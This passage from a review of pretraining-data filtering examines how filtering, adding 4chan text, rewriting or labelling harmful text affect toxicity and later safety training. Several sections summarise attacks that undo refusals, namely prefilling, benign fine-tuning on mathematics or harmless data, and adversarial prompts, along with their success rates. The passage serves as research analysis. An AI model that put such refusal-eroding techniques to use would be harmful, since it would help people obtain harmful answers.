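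Other evidence on toxicity filters is mixed. Welbl and colleagues found that models did moderately worse on LAMBADA, a test of following long passages, after they filtered C4 with Perspective. *Dolma* reports that 1.2-billion-parameter models performed better when trained on text filtered by two classifiers, which detect hate speech and sexual content, than on unfiltered text. A strict setting that removed 29% to 35% of the text generally beat a looser one that removed 5.5% to 7.3%, but the developers chose the looser one to keep enough text.

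The results may disagree because the Dolma filters delete single sentences, while Longpre and colleagues deleted whole documents. A long, informative page with one rude sentence would lose only that sentence under the first method but might be removed entirely under the second. Toxic documents in C4 are 2.5 times as long as average, so deleting them also removes a lot of ordinary text. The evaluations also differ, because the Dolma developers tested their models without fine-tuning.

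Larger models may also lose less of their ability to recognize toxic text when it is filtered out of their training data. Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text token by token and found that the resulting models were only slightly worse at telling medical from non-medical text, and that the gap closed as models grew. Nobody has shown that the same is true of toxicity. If it is, the trade-off in 1.5-billion-parameter models would be a poor guide to today's much larger ones.

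### Whether the capability gains last at scale

If quality filtering improves a model's abilities, developers may accept some extra toxicity in return. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto challenge the first half of that bargain in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They take 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and compare the whole sample with five filtered versions of it:

- pages in English (28.2% of the tokens)
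- pages without much repetition (45.3%)
- pages with at least two common English words such as "the" (50.4%)
- pages that pass a full set of rules modelled on the RefinedWeb corpus (13%)
- pages that pass the whole DCLM pipeline, including its instruction-similarity filter (2.1%).

For each version of the data, they varied the number of parameters and training steps to find the best result it could give with unlimited compute. They measured how well the models predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a synthetic corpus. Among models with 330 million parameters or more, those trained on unfiltered text eventually beat those trained on any of the five filtered versions. Small models did better with most of the filters. The result for larger models is surprising because two of the test corpora consist of filtered web text, which should have favoured the filtered versions.

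The DCLM version has only about 14 million tokens (2.1% of 670 million), which makes it awkward to compare with the unfiltered sample. The researchers therefore ran it again with 100 million tokens of DCLM text, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results with enough parameters and training. Results on three common benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

In one experiment on deliberately adding low-quality text, the researchers added web pages with the words on each page shuffled, leaving only the vocabulary intact. The added pages made a 15-million-parameter model worse but eventually improved a 330-million-parameter model, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as original text. The researchers expect the larger model to catch up even in that case.

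Their explanation is that a large model can handle different kinds of text in separate components, so that bad text does not interfere with good. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that has to learn several tasks with inputs that never overlap. With rank r, a measure of the model's capacity, the smallest achievable error is

error = noise + the sum of σⱼ² for all j > r

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure the size of the patterns to be learned, from largest to smallest. A model with too little capacity must give up the smaller patterns. Once r is at least as large as the number of patterns, the sum is zero and extra tasks cost nothing.

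This would protect a model's accuracy on ordinary text, but we can conclude little from it about toxicity. A model that handles abusive text separately could still produce it when a prompt resembles abuse, which RealToxicityPrompts tests. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto did not measure toxic output.

Their account of when filtering does help is closer to the subject. Consider the training examples similar to a given prompt, and let p be the share with the correct continuation. Let q be the rate at which the filter keeps the wrong ones, divided by the rate at which it keeps the correct ones. The filter's benefit, as a reduction in prediction error, is

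benefit = −ln(p + (1 − p) × q)

The benefit is positive only if q is below 1. With p = 0.9, a filter with q = 0.5 gains 0.05, while a filter with q = 2 loses 0.10. The ratio q has the same form as relative retention, with wrong answers in place of toxic text. By the same reasoning, which the paper does not apply to toxicity, a filter would make toxic continuations less likely only if it removed them more often than it removed harmless continuations of similar prompts.

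Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto argue that Common Crawl contains little text that filtering would need to remove. For some MMLU subjects, they searched for pages related to the questions and had a language model judge them. In college biology, an average of 2.67 pages supported the correct answer and 0.17 contradicted it.

No developer can yet train a model for long enough to justify dropping quality filters on these grounds. The training needed for unfiltered text to win grows faster than the amount of text. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating to the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl in DCLM's pool, the researchers predict that unfiltered text would overtake text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate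 for the largest pretraining runs, 5 × 10²⁶. The prediction assumes an ordinary dense model with no later training.

This does not contradict the gains that Longpre and colleagues found. Their baseline model trained on less than one full pass through C4, and Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto expect filtering to help in that situation. The word "unfiltered" also means different things in the two papers. C4 already excluded non-English and badly formed pages, while Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto used the raw crawl, which has a larger share of pornography. A developer who stopped filtering altogether would therefore not be returning to the baseline of Longpre and colleagues, and neither paper predicts how toxic the resulting model would be.

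### Newer filters and the missing replication

Researchers have often tested newer quality filters, but almost always for their effect on capabilities. *RedPajama* (2024) compared filters, including one in the style of PaLM, in models of 468 million and 1.6 billion parameters, measuring benchmark scores and how well the models predicted text from several domains. *SmolLM2* (2025) trained models on 350 billion tokens each of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. FineWeb-Edu gave better results on tests of school knowledge, such as MMLU and ARC, while DCLM did better on tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM nearly matched the better of the two on most of these tests.

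Some of the gains from quality filtering may come from test questions that leaked into the training text. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of English and French models, describes a test of quality classifiers on documents that included questions from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DCLM's classifier placed all of those questions in its top 5%. If copies on the web score as highly, a filter that keeps the top 10% of pages keeps all the leaked questions and makes them ten times as common in the corpus. A model trained on that corpus would do better on the benchmarks partly because it had seen the answers. Filtering can raise a corpus's toxic share in the same way.

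Nobody appears to have trained the same model with and without FineWeb-Edu's filter, or DCLM's, and compared how much toxic text the resulting models generate and how well they recognize it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) links filtering for educational content to lower toxicity, citing the FineWeb paper among others. This is plausible, since school material contains little profanity, and it would mean that FineWeb-Edu's filter behaves differently from Google's. But the FineWeb comparison measures how well models predict text from misogynist forums, not how toxic their own output is.

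No one can repeat the original experiment exactly, because Longpre and colleagues could not release their models or code, Google's classifier is proprietary, and Perspective closes at the end of 2026. A new study would need an open quality filter, a toxicity measure that will remain available, and repeated runs. The two C4 baselines differ by about 4.5% on toxic generation. Taking that gap as a rough guide to the noise, a few runs per filter could detect a 10% rise, but detecting a 4% rise would take ten or more. If the baselines are two tests of one model rather than two separately trained models, the true noise is probably larger.

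## Pretraining experiments that add toxic text

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic generation before any safety training, so their experiment cannot show whether a model that saw little toxic text is harder to make safe afterwards. The most direct test of this is *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, which Kenneth Li and three Harvard colleagues presented at ICML in 2025. They added toxic text to the pretraining data of small models. This made the models more toxic before any intervention, but after steering or preference optimisation they were less toxic than models pretrained without the added text.

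### Why a rare concept may be hard to steer

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations, which one can picture as points in a space with many dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. Steering moves the activations along one of these directions to change what the model writes. Moving them along the direction for French, for example, makes the model more likely to write French.

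A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions of some concepts must overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied it in very small networks. Overlap causes errors because a model that detects one concept also partly detects its neighbour. Training mainly reduces the errors that add the most to the total loss, and an error on a concept found in one passage in ten adds a hundred times as much as the same error on a concept found in one in a thousand. Training should therefore make common concepts overlap less than rare ones. The features represented by the toy networks in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) did tend to be the more frequent ones.

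The Harvard researchers suspected that filtering makes a model's direction for toxicity overlap with its directions for other concepts. If it overlaps with the direction for medical vocabulary, for example, pushing the model away from toxicity also damages its medical writing. A model trained on more toxic text might represent toxicity in a more separate direction, which a developer could then suppress with less damage.

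They call the degree of overlap entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction of concept i, written as an arrow of length 1, then

entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

The product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. The formula ignores the sign because opposite directions also interfere, since pushing one concept down pushes the other up. Moving the activations 10 units along vᵢ moves them 10 × (vᵢ · vⱼ) units along vⱼ. The activations therefore move 8 units along the worst-affected neighbour's direction at an entanglement of 0.8, and 4 units at 0.4.

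### The toy experiment

To test whether rare concepts are more entangled, the researchers trained tiny transformers with four dimensions on artificial sequences. Three rules each cycled through the same four symbols in their own way, giving 12 distinct sequences, which the researchers treated as features. They made one rule's sequences rarer than the others and trained ten networks on each mixture.

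The sequences from the rare rule had the highest entanglement. As the researchers added more of these sequences, their entanglement fell sharply towards the other sequences' average of about 0.8. For 12 directions in four dimensions, the highest entanglement must be at least √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43. Even the common features were well above this minimum, so these networks did not spread their features evenly.

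The experiment supports the idea that a rare concept is more entangled than a common one. It does not show that a concept keeps getting less entangled once it is as common as its neighbours. The artificial sequences were also unrelated in meaning, whereas real concepts often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words in real text and found that overlap between the directions for related words can help. For instance, the direction for "December" partly supports "Christmas", and the two words often appear together. Toxicity probably overlaps with anger and swearing in the same way. The entanglement measure counts such overlap as a defect, although someone steering a model away from toxicity may not mind if it also swears less.

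### Adding 4chan to C4

For the main experiment, the researchers trained models with the architecture of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every model was trained on the same 20.1 billion tokens of C4, so a worse result cannot come from a loss of ordinary text. The researchers added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules, in steps of 5% up to 25%, and trained two models with different random seeds at each step. The models with more 4chan text also trained for longer, up to 25.7 billion tokens in total. These totals imply that the highest setting was about 22% 4chan, so the percentages are approximate.

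The paper simplifies by treating C4 as almost entirely clean and 4chan as almost entirely toxic. Mendu and colleagues found toxic material on 2.1% of C4's pages, and many 4chan posts are harmless. The "0%" model was therefore trained on some toxic text, perhaps 400 million tokens if toxic pages are of average length.

Adding 4chan data steadily improved toxicity recognition on ToxiGen, where the researchers gave each model four worked examples and asked for a yes or no answer. This agrees with what Longpre and colleagues found when they removed toxic text. General ability barely changed. Among models trained on equal numbers of tokens, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% with 20% 4chan, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. The average over eight other benchmarks stayed between 0.51 and 0.52.

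### What the probes measured

The researchers next tested how clearly the models represent toxicity internally. They used probes, simple linear classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a text is toxic. They fitted one probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between words, using 8,960 human-labeled texts from ToxiGen.

Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan text were more accurate on average than probes on the model trained without any, but the gain was small (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18, apparently in percentage points). The model trained with 4chan text also had more heads with high accuracy. The researchers put more weight on the best heads because their steering method changes only those.

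They also looked up the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic items for the model trained without 4chan and 11 for the model trained with it. Most of the other items are meaningless word fragments. Both lists also contain plain names for minority groups, such as "Gay" in one and "Jews" in the other. The probes may therefore be partly detecting mentions of minorities, a mistake that toxicity classifiers also make.

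The paper's abstract states that toxicity becomes less entangled as the share of toxic data grows. However, the researchers measured entanglement only in the toy networks, because computing it requires the directions of all the other concepts, and nobody has a complete list of those for a real model. Probe accuracy shows how well toxicity can be separated from non-toxicity, but a concept could be easy to detect and still share its direction with something useful.

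### Toxicity after steering

The steering method, inference-time intervention, shifts the activations of selected attention heads while the model writes. The researchers applied it to 30 heads at strengths of 4, 8 and 12. They also tried a simpler treatment, a written instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content. Each model then continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective rated the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The last two columns show prediction loss on ordinary web text, which rises as the model loses fluency. Lower is better in every column.

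| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
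| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model that had seen 4chan was more toxic on both tests than the model trained on C4 alone, by about 20% on one and 48% on the other. With every treatment, it was the less toxic of the two. The most striking result came from weak steering, which cut the 4chan model's ToxiGen score to less than half that of the C4-only model, with very little loss of fluency in either model.

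Strong steering raised the 4chan model's perplexity by 84%, compared with 32% for the other model. This appears to conflict with the theory, which predicts that a push of a given size does less damage when the toxicity direction is cleaner. However, the pushes may not have been equal. In its original 2023 form, inference-time intervention multiplies the chosen strength by how much the activations normally vary along the direction. The activations of a model trained on both 4chan and C4 probably vary more along the toxicity direction, so the same setting would move them further.

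Comparing the models at equal fluency is fairer than comparing them at equal steering strength. The table below linearly interpolates between the published results to estimate how toxic the C4-only model would be if it were steered just enough to match the other model's loss.

| Prediction loss | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
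|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |

The advantage remains large on ToxiGen. On RealToxicityPrompts, it is modest at a loss of 2.65 and almost nothing at 2.85. The researchers also fitted their probes on ToxiGen texts, which could make steering look better on that test than on others. The evidence that toxic pretraining data improves the trade-off between toxicity and fluency is therefore much stronger for light steering than for heavy.

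Research on steering in general supports parts of the mechanism. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 pairs of contrasting concepts and found that concepts are easier to steer when the model's representation of them is linearly readable and aligned with its output vocabulary. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) links steering success to how well a model's activations separate positive from negative examples. Neither result explains why a rise of about one point in average probe accuracy would halve toxicity, so if the mechanism is right, the few best heads must matter a great deal. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that success rises and then falls as steering gets stronger, which is another reason not to compare two models at one fixed strength.

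### Toxicity after later training

Developers more often make a model safe by training it further than by steering it, so the researchers also applied supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation to models pretrained on different amounts of 4chan text.

| 4chan text added | ToxiGen, fine-tuning | RealToxicityPrompts, fine-tuning | ToxiGen, preference optimisation | RealToxicityPrompts, preference optimisation |
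|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed the extra toxicity that 4chan data had caused but did little more. The model pretrained on 10% 4chan data ended up 1.7 points less toxic on ToxiGen than the model without any, and the paper doesn't report how much these figures vary between seeds. Preference optimisation made a much larger difference, leaving the 10% model less than half as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts as the model without 4chan data. The two models had nearly the same prediction loss (2.73 and 2.71).

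Toxicity after preference optimisation was lowest with 10% to 15% 4chan text and then began to rise. With steering, toxicity followed a similar curve and was lowest at 10%, though even the models with more 4chan text were less toxic than the model trained on C4 alone. The researchers chose 10% for their main comparison after seeing these results, which slightly biases the comparison in its favour. Toxicity varied little near the minimum, however, so the choice probably made little difference. They describe 10% as the best value for models and datasets of this size and advise developers to find their own.

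Neither kind of later training specifically targeted toxicity. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a general collection that mostly rewards helpful answers. Training on it lowered the ToxiGen score of the model trained only on C4 by just 2.5 points from the untreated level. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found in *Similar Models Learn Differently* that preference optimisation on the same collection made small models refuse fewer harmful requests. Preference data about toxicity might lower a C4-only model's score much further, which could shrink the advantage of including 4chan data in pretraining.

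### Other explanations for the gain

The researchers infer that toxic text gave the models a better concept of toxicity. A simpler explanation may be that the models learned a concept of 4chan. The forum has its own slang, short posts and hostile tone, and C4 contains little similar text. A model trained on both could learn two ways of writing, with most of the abuse in one of them. Any treatment that favours ordinary prose, including helpfulness training or an instruction to be respectful, would then remove much of the abuse.

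This would explain why general preference data worked so well, but it would also mean that the gain depends on toxic text being easy to tell apart from other text. Toxic passages in novels, news comments and political essays share their style with harmless text, so they might be much harder for a model to tell apart. Adding the same amount of toxic text from ordinary web pages would distinguish the two explanations, but nobody appears to have tried it.

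Rathi and Radford offer a related explanation for why filtering out medical text did not make their models harder to control. A model that has seen no medical text can learn to refuse medical questions because they look unfamiliar, whereas toxic text uses words the model has seen in harmless contexts. Consistent with this, their models still recognised medical text but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Filtering may therefore leave a model able to recognise a topic but poor at distinctions within it.

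### How common a concept needs to be

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. For each kind, they tested whether a linear formula could approximate the model's own computation and whether using it to edit the model's activations changed the answer as intended. The success of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the two names in a fact appeared together in the pretraining text. Nearly perfect linear representations appeared once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 times for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. This held regardless of when in pretraining the model reached the threshold.

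This is good evidence that frequency shapes internal representations, but it only partly fits the 4chan result. The thresholds are for pairs of names, so they do not transfer directly to toxicity, which is a broad property of text. Still, a model trained on 20 billion tokens of C4 has probably seen toxic language many thousands of times. If models learned toxicity the way they learn facts, this one would already have a usable direction for it, and more examples would add little. That fits the small average gain in probe accuracy but not the large gain from light steering.

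The closest thing to an independent check is *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, which trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Under ordinary sampling, models trained only on text judged safe were the least safe before any later training. But the other models' training data included examples of refusals and harmful pages that a separate model had rewritten with warnings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exposure to toxic text. Probes separated safe from unsafe text slightly better in the models that received this material earlier.

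Lu and colleagues tested whether a small amount of pretraining text can change how a model responds to later training. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2 model with a billion parameters, trained each on 500 million tokens from a different source, and then gave all six the same fine-tuning and preference optimisation. One source contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on this source refused harmful requests no more often than a copy trained on FineWeb-Edu. Preference optimisation then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points for the FineWeb-Edu copy and by 24.0 points for the copy trained on harmful scenarios and critiques.

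The effect depended on order and dose. When 500 million tokens of DCLM text followed the safety text, most of the protection vanished. The protection also shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 as the researchers added the same 500 million tokens to models that had already trained for longer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which inserted synthetic stories about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems, also found larger effects on untreated models when the text came late. The 4chan experiment did not vary when the toxic text appeared, so the best share of toxic text might differ if it came early or late.

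The protection that Lu and colleagues found was also imprecise, since the model with safety text refused more harmless requests too. A separate classifier measured at most a weak difference in how harmful its answers were. Because the critiques came with the harmful scenarios, the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing harm from the effect of seeing it criticised.

### How far the 4chan result reaches

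The evidence is too narrow to give the "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data that the researchers promise in the paper's introduction. They trained two small models per setting, on about a ninth of the text that Longpre and colleagues used, and drew all the toxic text from one extreme source. They only added toxic text, so the results cannot show what happens when the toxic share falls below C4's. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment at a larger scale or with another source.

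The researchers also tested the models on 200 adversarial prompts, which are written to make a model produce harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46% of prompts against the C4-only model and 38.5% against the model with 10% 4chan. If the models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight. Without steering, the success rates were nearly the same, at 80% and 82% respectively. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* nevertheless cites the 4chan study for the claim that filtering out harmful text can make models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

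The benefit also depends on someone applying the treatment. Anyone who downloads an openly released model can run it without steering and get the more toxic version. Preference optimisation is harder to leave out because it changes the model's parameters, but users can still avoid it if the developer also publishes the untreated base model.

### What it implies for quality filters

The 4chan result applies to a quality filter only if the filter changes the toxic share of the corpus. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's audit, the two reference-similarity classifiers slightly raised that share. If the result holds for such small changes, models trained on the filtered text would be a little more toxic at first and a little easier to detoxify. It is unknown whether FineWeb-Edu and DCLM keep toxic text at a higher or lower rate than other text, so the result can't yet be used to predict even the direction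 of their effect.

Adding the first 5% of 4chan text lowered toxicity after preference optimisation by about 5 points on ToxiGen and 10 on RealToxicityPrompts. If 4chan were wholly toxic and the same slope continued below C4's level, a filter that halved C4's toxic share, from 2.1% to about 1%, would leave the model about 1 point more toxic on ToxiGen and 2 points more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts after the same treatment. These changes are small relative to the starting scores of 39 and 30. But in the toy experiment entanglement rose steeply for the rarest features, so removing nearly all toxic text could raise toxicity by more than estimated here.

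The kind of toxic text matters as well as its share. A filter that scores Wikipedia and books highly would probably discard 4chan-style posts and keep novels with abusive dialogue. Its relative retention could be above 1 even if it removed most of the openly hostile text that made the Harvard models easier to detoxify.

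## Safety training after harmful text is removed, labelled or rewritten

The 4chan experiment raised the toxic share of the training text, whereas developers who filter try to lower it. A few teams have come close to testing the effect of lowering it by giving the same safety training to models pretrained on filtered and unfiltered text. But almost all of their filters target harmful text rather than low-quality text, and the teams tend to measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, such as one for help with tax fraud, rather than how often it writes insults.

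### What developers report

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second generation of open models, reports that the company excluded some websites full of personal information from the pretraining data but did no additional filtering. Meta wanted the models to be useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech and to avoid accidentally erasing some demographic groups from the data. The paper adds that models trained on less aggressively filtered text "required fewer examples to achieve reasonable safety-alignment".

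This is the fourth claim in the chain, and it comes from developers who had the models needed to check it. But they give no figures, don't name the models they compared and don't define "reasonable", so nobody outside Meta can test the claim. They also cite earlier research for the idea, including the papers by Xu and colleagues and by Welbl and colleagues. Neither paper counted how many safety examples a filtered model needs, and Xu and colleagues did not filter pretraining data.

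Meta measured the toxicity of its corpus by running a classifier line by line on a 10% sample. About 0.2% of documents had an average score of 0.5 or more. Averaging can miss hateful passages, since a page with eight hateful lines and twelve harmless ones would score about 0.4 and count as clean. Still, if clearly hateful documents were that rare, an aggressive filter must remove mostly borderline or harmless pages, and any effect on safety training could come from losing those.

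The decision may have made the models more toxic before safety training. On ToxiGen, 21.3% of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's continuations were toxic, compared with 14.5% for Falcon, a rival model of the same size. Among larger models the difference was small and in the opposite direction. Meta's developers suspected that light filtering explained why Llama 2 did no better than its rivals on toxicity, and warned others not to deploy the models without significant safety tuning.

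Many developers have since chosen to filter. Rathi and Radford cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta as evidence that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. The Meta document is the report on Llama 3, the successor to Llama 2. It is harder to establish exactly what these companies remove, because many of the 55 technical reports that Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed cover filtering in a sentence or two.

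Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific than most about what was filtered. Beam is an open model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for any one token. Its developers removed "not safe for work" material and redacted sensitive personal data. The introduction calls this filtering out harmful content, but the safety section lists no filter for hatred, threats or weapons, and the developers leave filters for individual harms to future models.

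Quality filtering was a separate and much larger step. After removing duplicates, Reflection had 47 trillion tokens of ordinary English web text, and rules and a quality classifier cut this to 6.7 trillion. The developers trained their own classifier because those behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu agreed poorly with human judgement. On a small set of hand-picked pages, the two scored an AUC of 0.65 and 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. The set included well-written documents on taboo subjects, presumably to check that a classifier judged the writing rather than the subject. Reflection chose its filter mainly by how much computation it saved in reaching a given prediction error, which does not measure harm.

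In Reflection's own tests after safety training, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Without a version of Beam trained on unfiltered text, we can't tell from these figures whether the filtering helped or hurt.

### Filtering compared with rewriting

The most direct trial is *Safety Pretraining*, which varied the pretraining text, gave every model the same kind of safety training and then tried to weaken its effects. It first scored pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. GPT-4o-mini rated a sample and gave a short reason for each score. Two cheaper classifiers then scored the full corpus, and the paper used the higher of their scores to miss as little harm as possible.

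Some candidate classifiers raised too many false alarms to be usable. A version of Llama 3.1, for example, gave an article about motorised sunglasses a 4 for supposedly suggesting self-harm and exposure to radiation. The pair that the researchers chose was better but still rated many safe pages as harmful, so a model trained only on pages scored 0 also lost a good deal of harmless text.

The researchers trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on several versions of the corpus. One contained everything, and another only the pages scored 0. The remaining versions added material to the safe pages in steps:

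- Pages scored 1 to 3, which Llama 3.1 rewrote to explain the risks. In one example, a caption about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation between a parent and a child.
- Dialogues based on pages scored 4 or 5, in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses and explains why.
- "Moral education" texts, which turn those refusals into articles.

The researchers then trained all the models to follow instructions, using a mix of data that included examples of refusing harmful requests. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The problems are harmless, but training on them tends to erode a model's refusals, as ordinary customisation by a customer might. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning, and its average score on nine benchmarks of general ability.

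| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Pages scored 0 and rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% | – |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Filtering alone produced the least safe model. The researchers conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. But the gap between the first two rows is only 5 points, and a gap that small would need about 770 test prompts per model to exceed two standard errors, even ignoring variation between training runs. The 10-point improvement from adding rewritten pages would need only about 180, so it is the more reliable result.

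The result for the rewritten pages is more informative about filtering than the result for the refusals and moral education. The rewritten pages covered harmful subjects in a careful tone, so the filtered model may have lacked knowledge of those subjects rather than exposure to abuse. In the explanation for the 4chan result, by contrast, the abusive text itself was useful. The refusals and moral education amount to safety training at an earlier stage, and a developer could add them to any corpus.

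Straight after pretraining, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the full safety version 11%. The researchers describe both rates as near zero after safety training. But they also write that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled after the mathematics training, which implies that it had been about 10%. They compared all five versions only after the mathematics training, so the effect of filtering alone at the earlier stages is unknown.

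A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, compared four models. One saw only safe pages throughout pretraining. The other three also saw rewritten pages and refusals, starting at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. After safety training, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest under ordinary sampling and resisted automatically generated attacks better than the other two. None of the four models trained on unfiltered text, so the experiment cannot show that filtering is worse than not filtering.

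### Unsafe answers built from safe text

Filtering assumes that a model cannot learn harmful behaviour from harmless pages. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, argue that it can, and built an artificial world to show it. Their MedSafetyWorld contains 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 invented health outcomes, some of them dangerous. The training text states which drugs cause which outcomes, and each statement runs in one of two directions:

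| | Safe outcome | Dangerous outcome |
|---|---|---|
| From drug to outcome | Drug A lowers blood pressure | Drug B causes heart failure |
| From outcome to drug | To lower blood pressure, use drug A | To cause heart failure, use drug B |

Only the bottom-right cell counts as harmful, because it tells a reader how to hurt someone. The statement above it warns about a side effect.

The researchers pretrained models of 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of this text. One filter removed only the harmful statements, so the model still learned that drug B causes heart failure, and it learned from the safe outcomes how to go from an outcome back to a drug. Each lesson is harmless, but together they are enough to answer the harmful question.

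The researchers then trained all the models to refuse harmful requests, and all of them refused when asked directly. The researchers got around the refusals in two ways. In a prefilling attack, they wrote the first word of the answer and let the model continue. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on harmless examples. The filtered model gave the harmful answer 30.6% of the time under prefilling and 43.2% of the time after fine-tuning. A model trained on rewritten versions of the harmful statements did so more often, at 43.0% and 62.0%.

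A stricter filter that removed every mention of a dangerous outcome brought both figures close to zero but cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Li and Tang's team take this as evidence that strict filtering makes a model less useful. However, much of the loss comes from the test itself, because one of its three question types asks about dangerous side effects, which the strict filter had removed. If the three types counted equally and the model failed every question of that type while doing as well as before on the other two, it would score about 49%. The filter may have done little harm to the model's accuracy on other subjects.

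Rewriting worked better than filtering in *Safety Pretraining* but worse in this trial, probably because the harm takes a different form in each. In the artificial world, the harm is a fact, so a rewritten statement that warns against using drug B to cause heart failure still reveals that the drug can cause it. On the web, much of the harm, including most toxicity, is in the writer's attitude, which rewriting can remove while keeping the information.

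In the artificial world, the filtered model learned to refuse direct requests as the others did, so the experiment gives no evidence that filtering interferes with safety training. But filtering left behind abilities that an attacker can recover. It probably also leaves behind the ability to insult, since insults consist largely of ordinary words. A model that has read many harmless descriptions of a group and many hostile scenes in novels has most of what it needs to insult that group, even if no page in its corpus does.

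### Labelling harmful text and keeping it

A developer can label toxic text instead of deleting it, so that the model learns both what such text looks like and that it is toxic. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists this annotation as a separate strategy from filtering. Of two early methods from Prabhumoye and colleagues, MEDA adds a document's toxicity score to it as metadata, and INST adds an instruction in words that indicates whether the text is toxic. When the model is in use, a developer can supply the label for harmless text to steer the model towards such text.

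Labelling toxic text instead of deleting it might avoid the trade-off between toxic generation and toxicity recognition. Suppose that 2% of a corpus is toxic and a classifier finds four-fifths of it, with no false alarms. Whether the flagged text is labelled or deleted, the toxic share of the unflagged text is 0.4 / 98.4, or about 0.4%. With labels, however, the model still learns from the flagged 1.6% of the corpus.

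*Safety Pretraining* tested a version of this on top of its other changes. In every page that its classifiers considered unsafe, it inserted a special marker at random positions, equal to 5% of the page's length. When the model later writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam considers several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker. After the mathematics training, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded when the marker had been used in pretraining, compared with about 30% when it was introduced only during instruction training.

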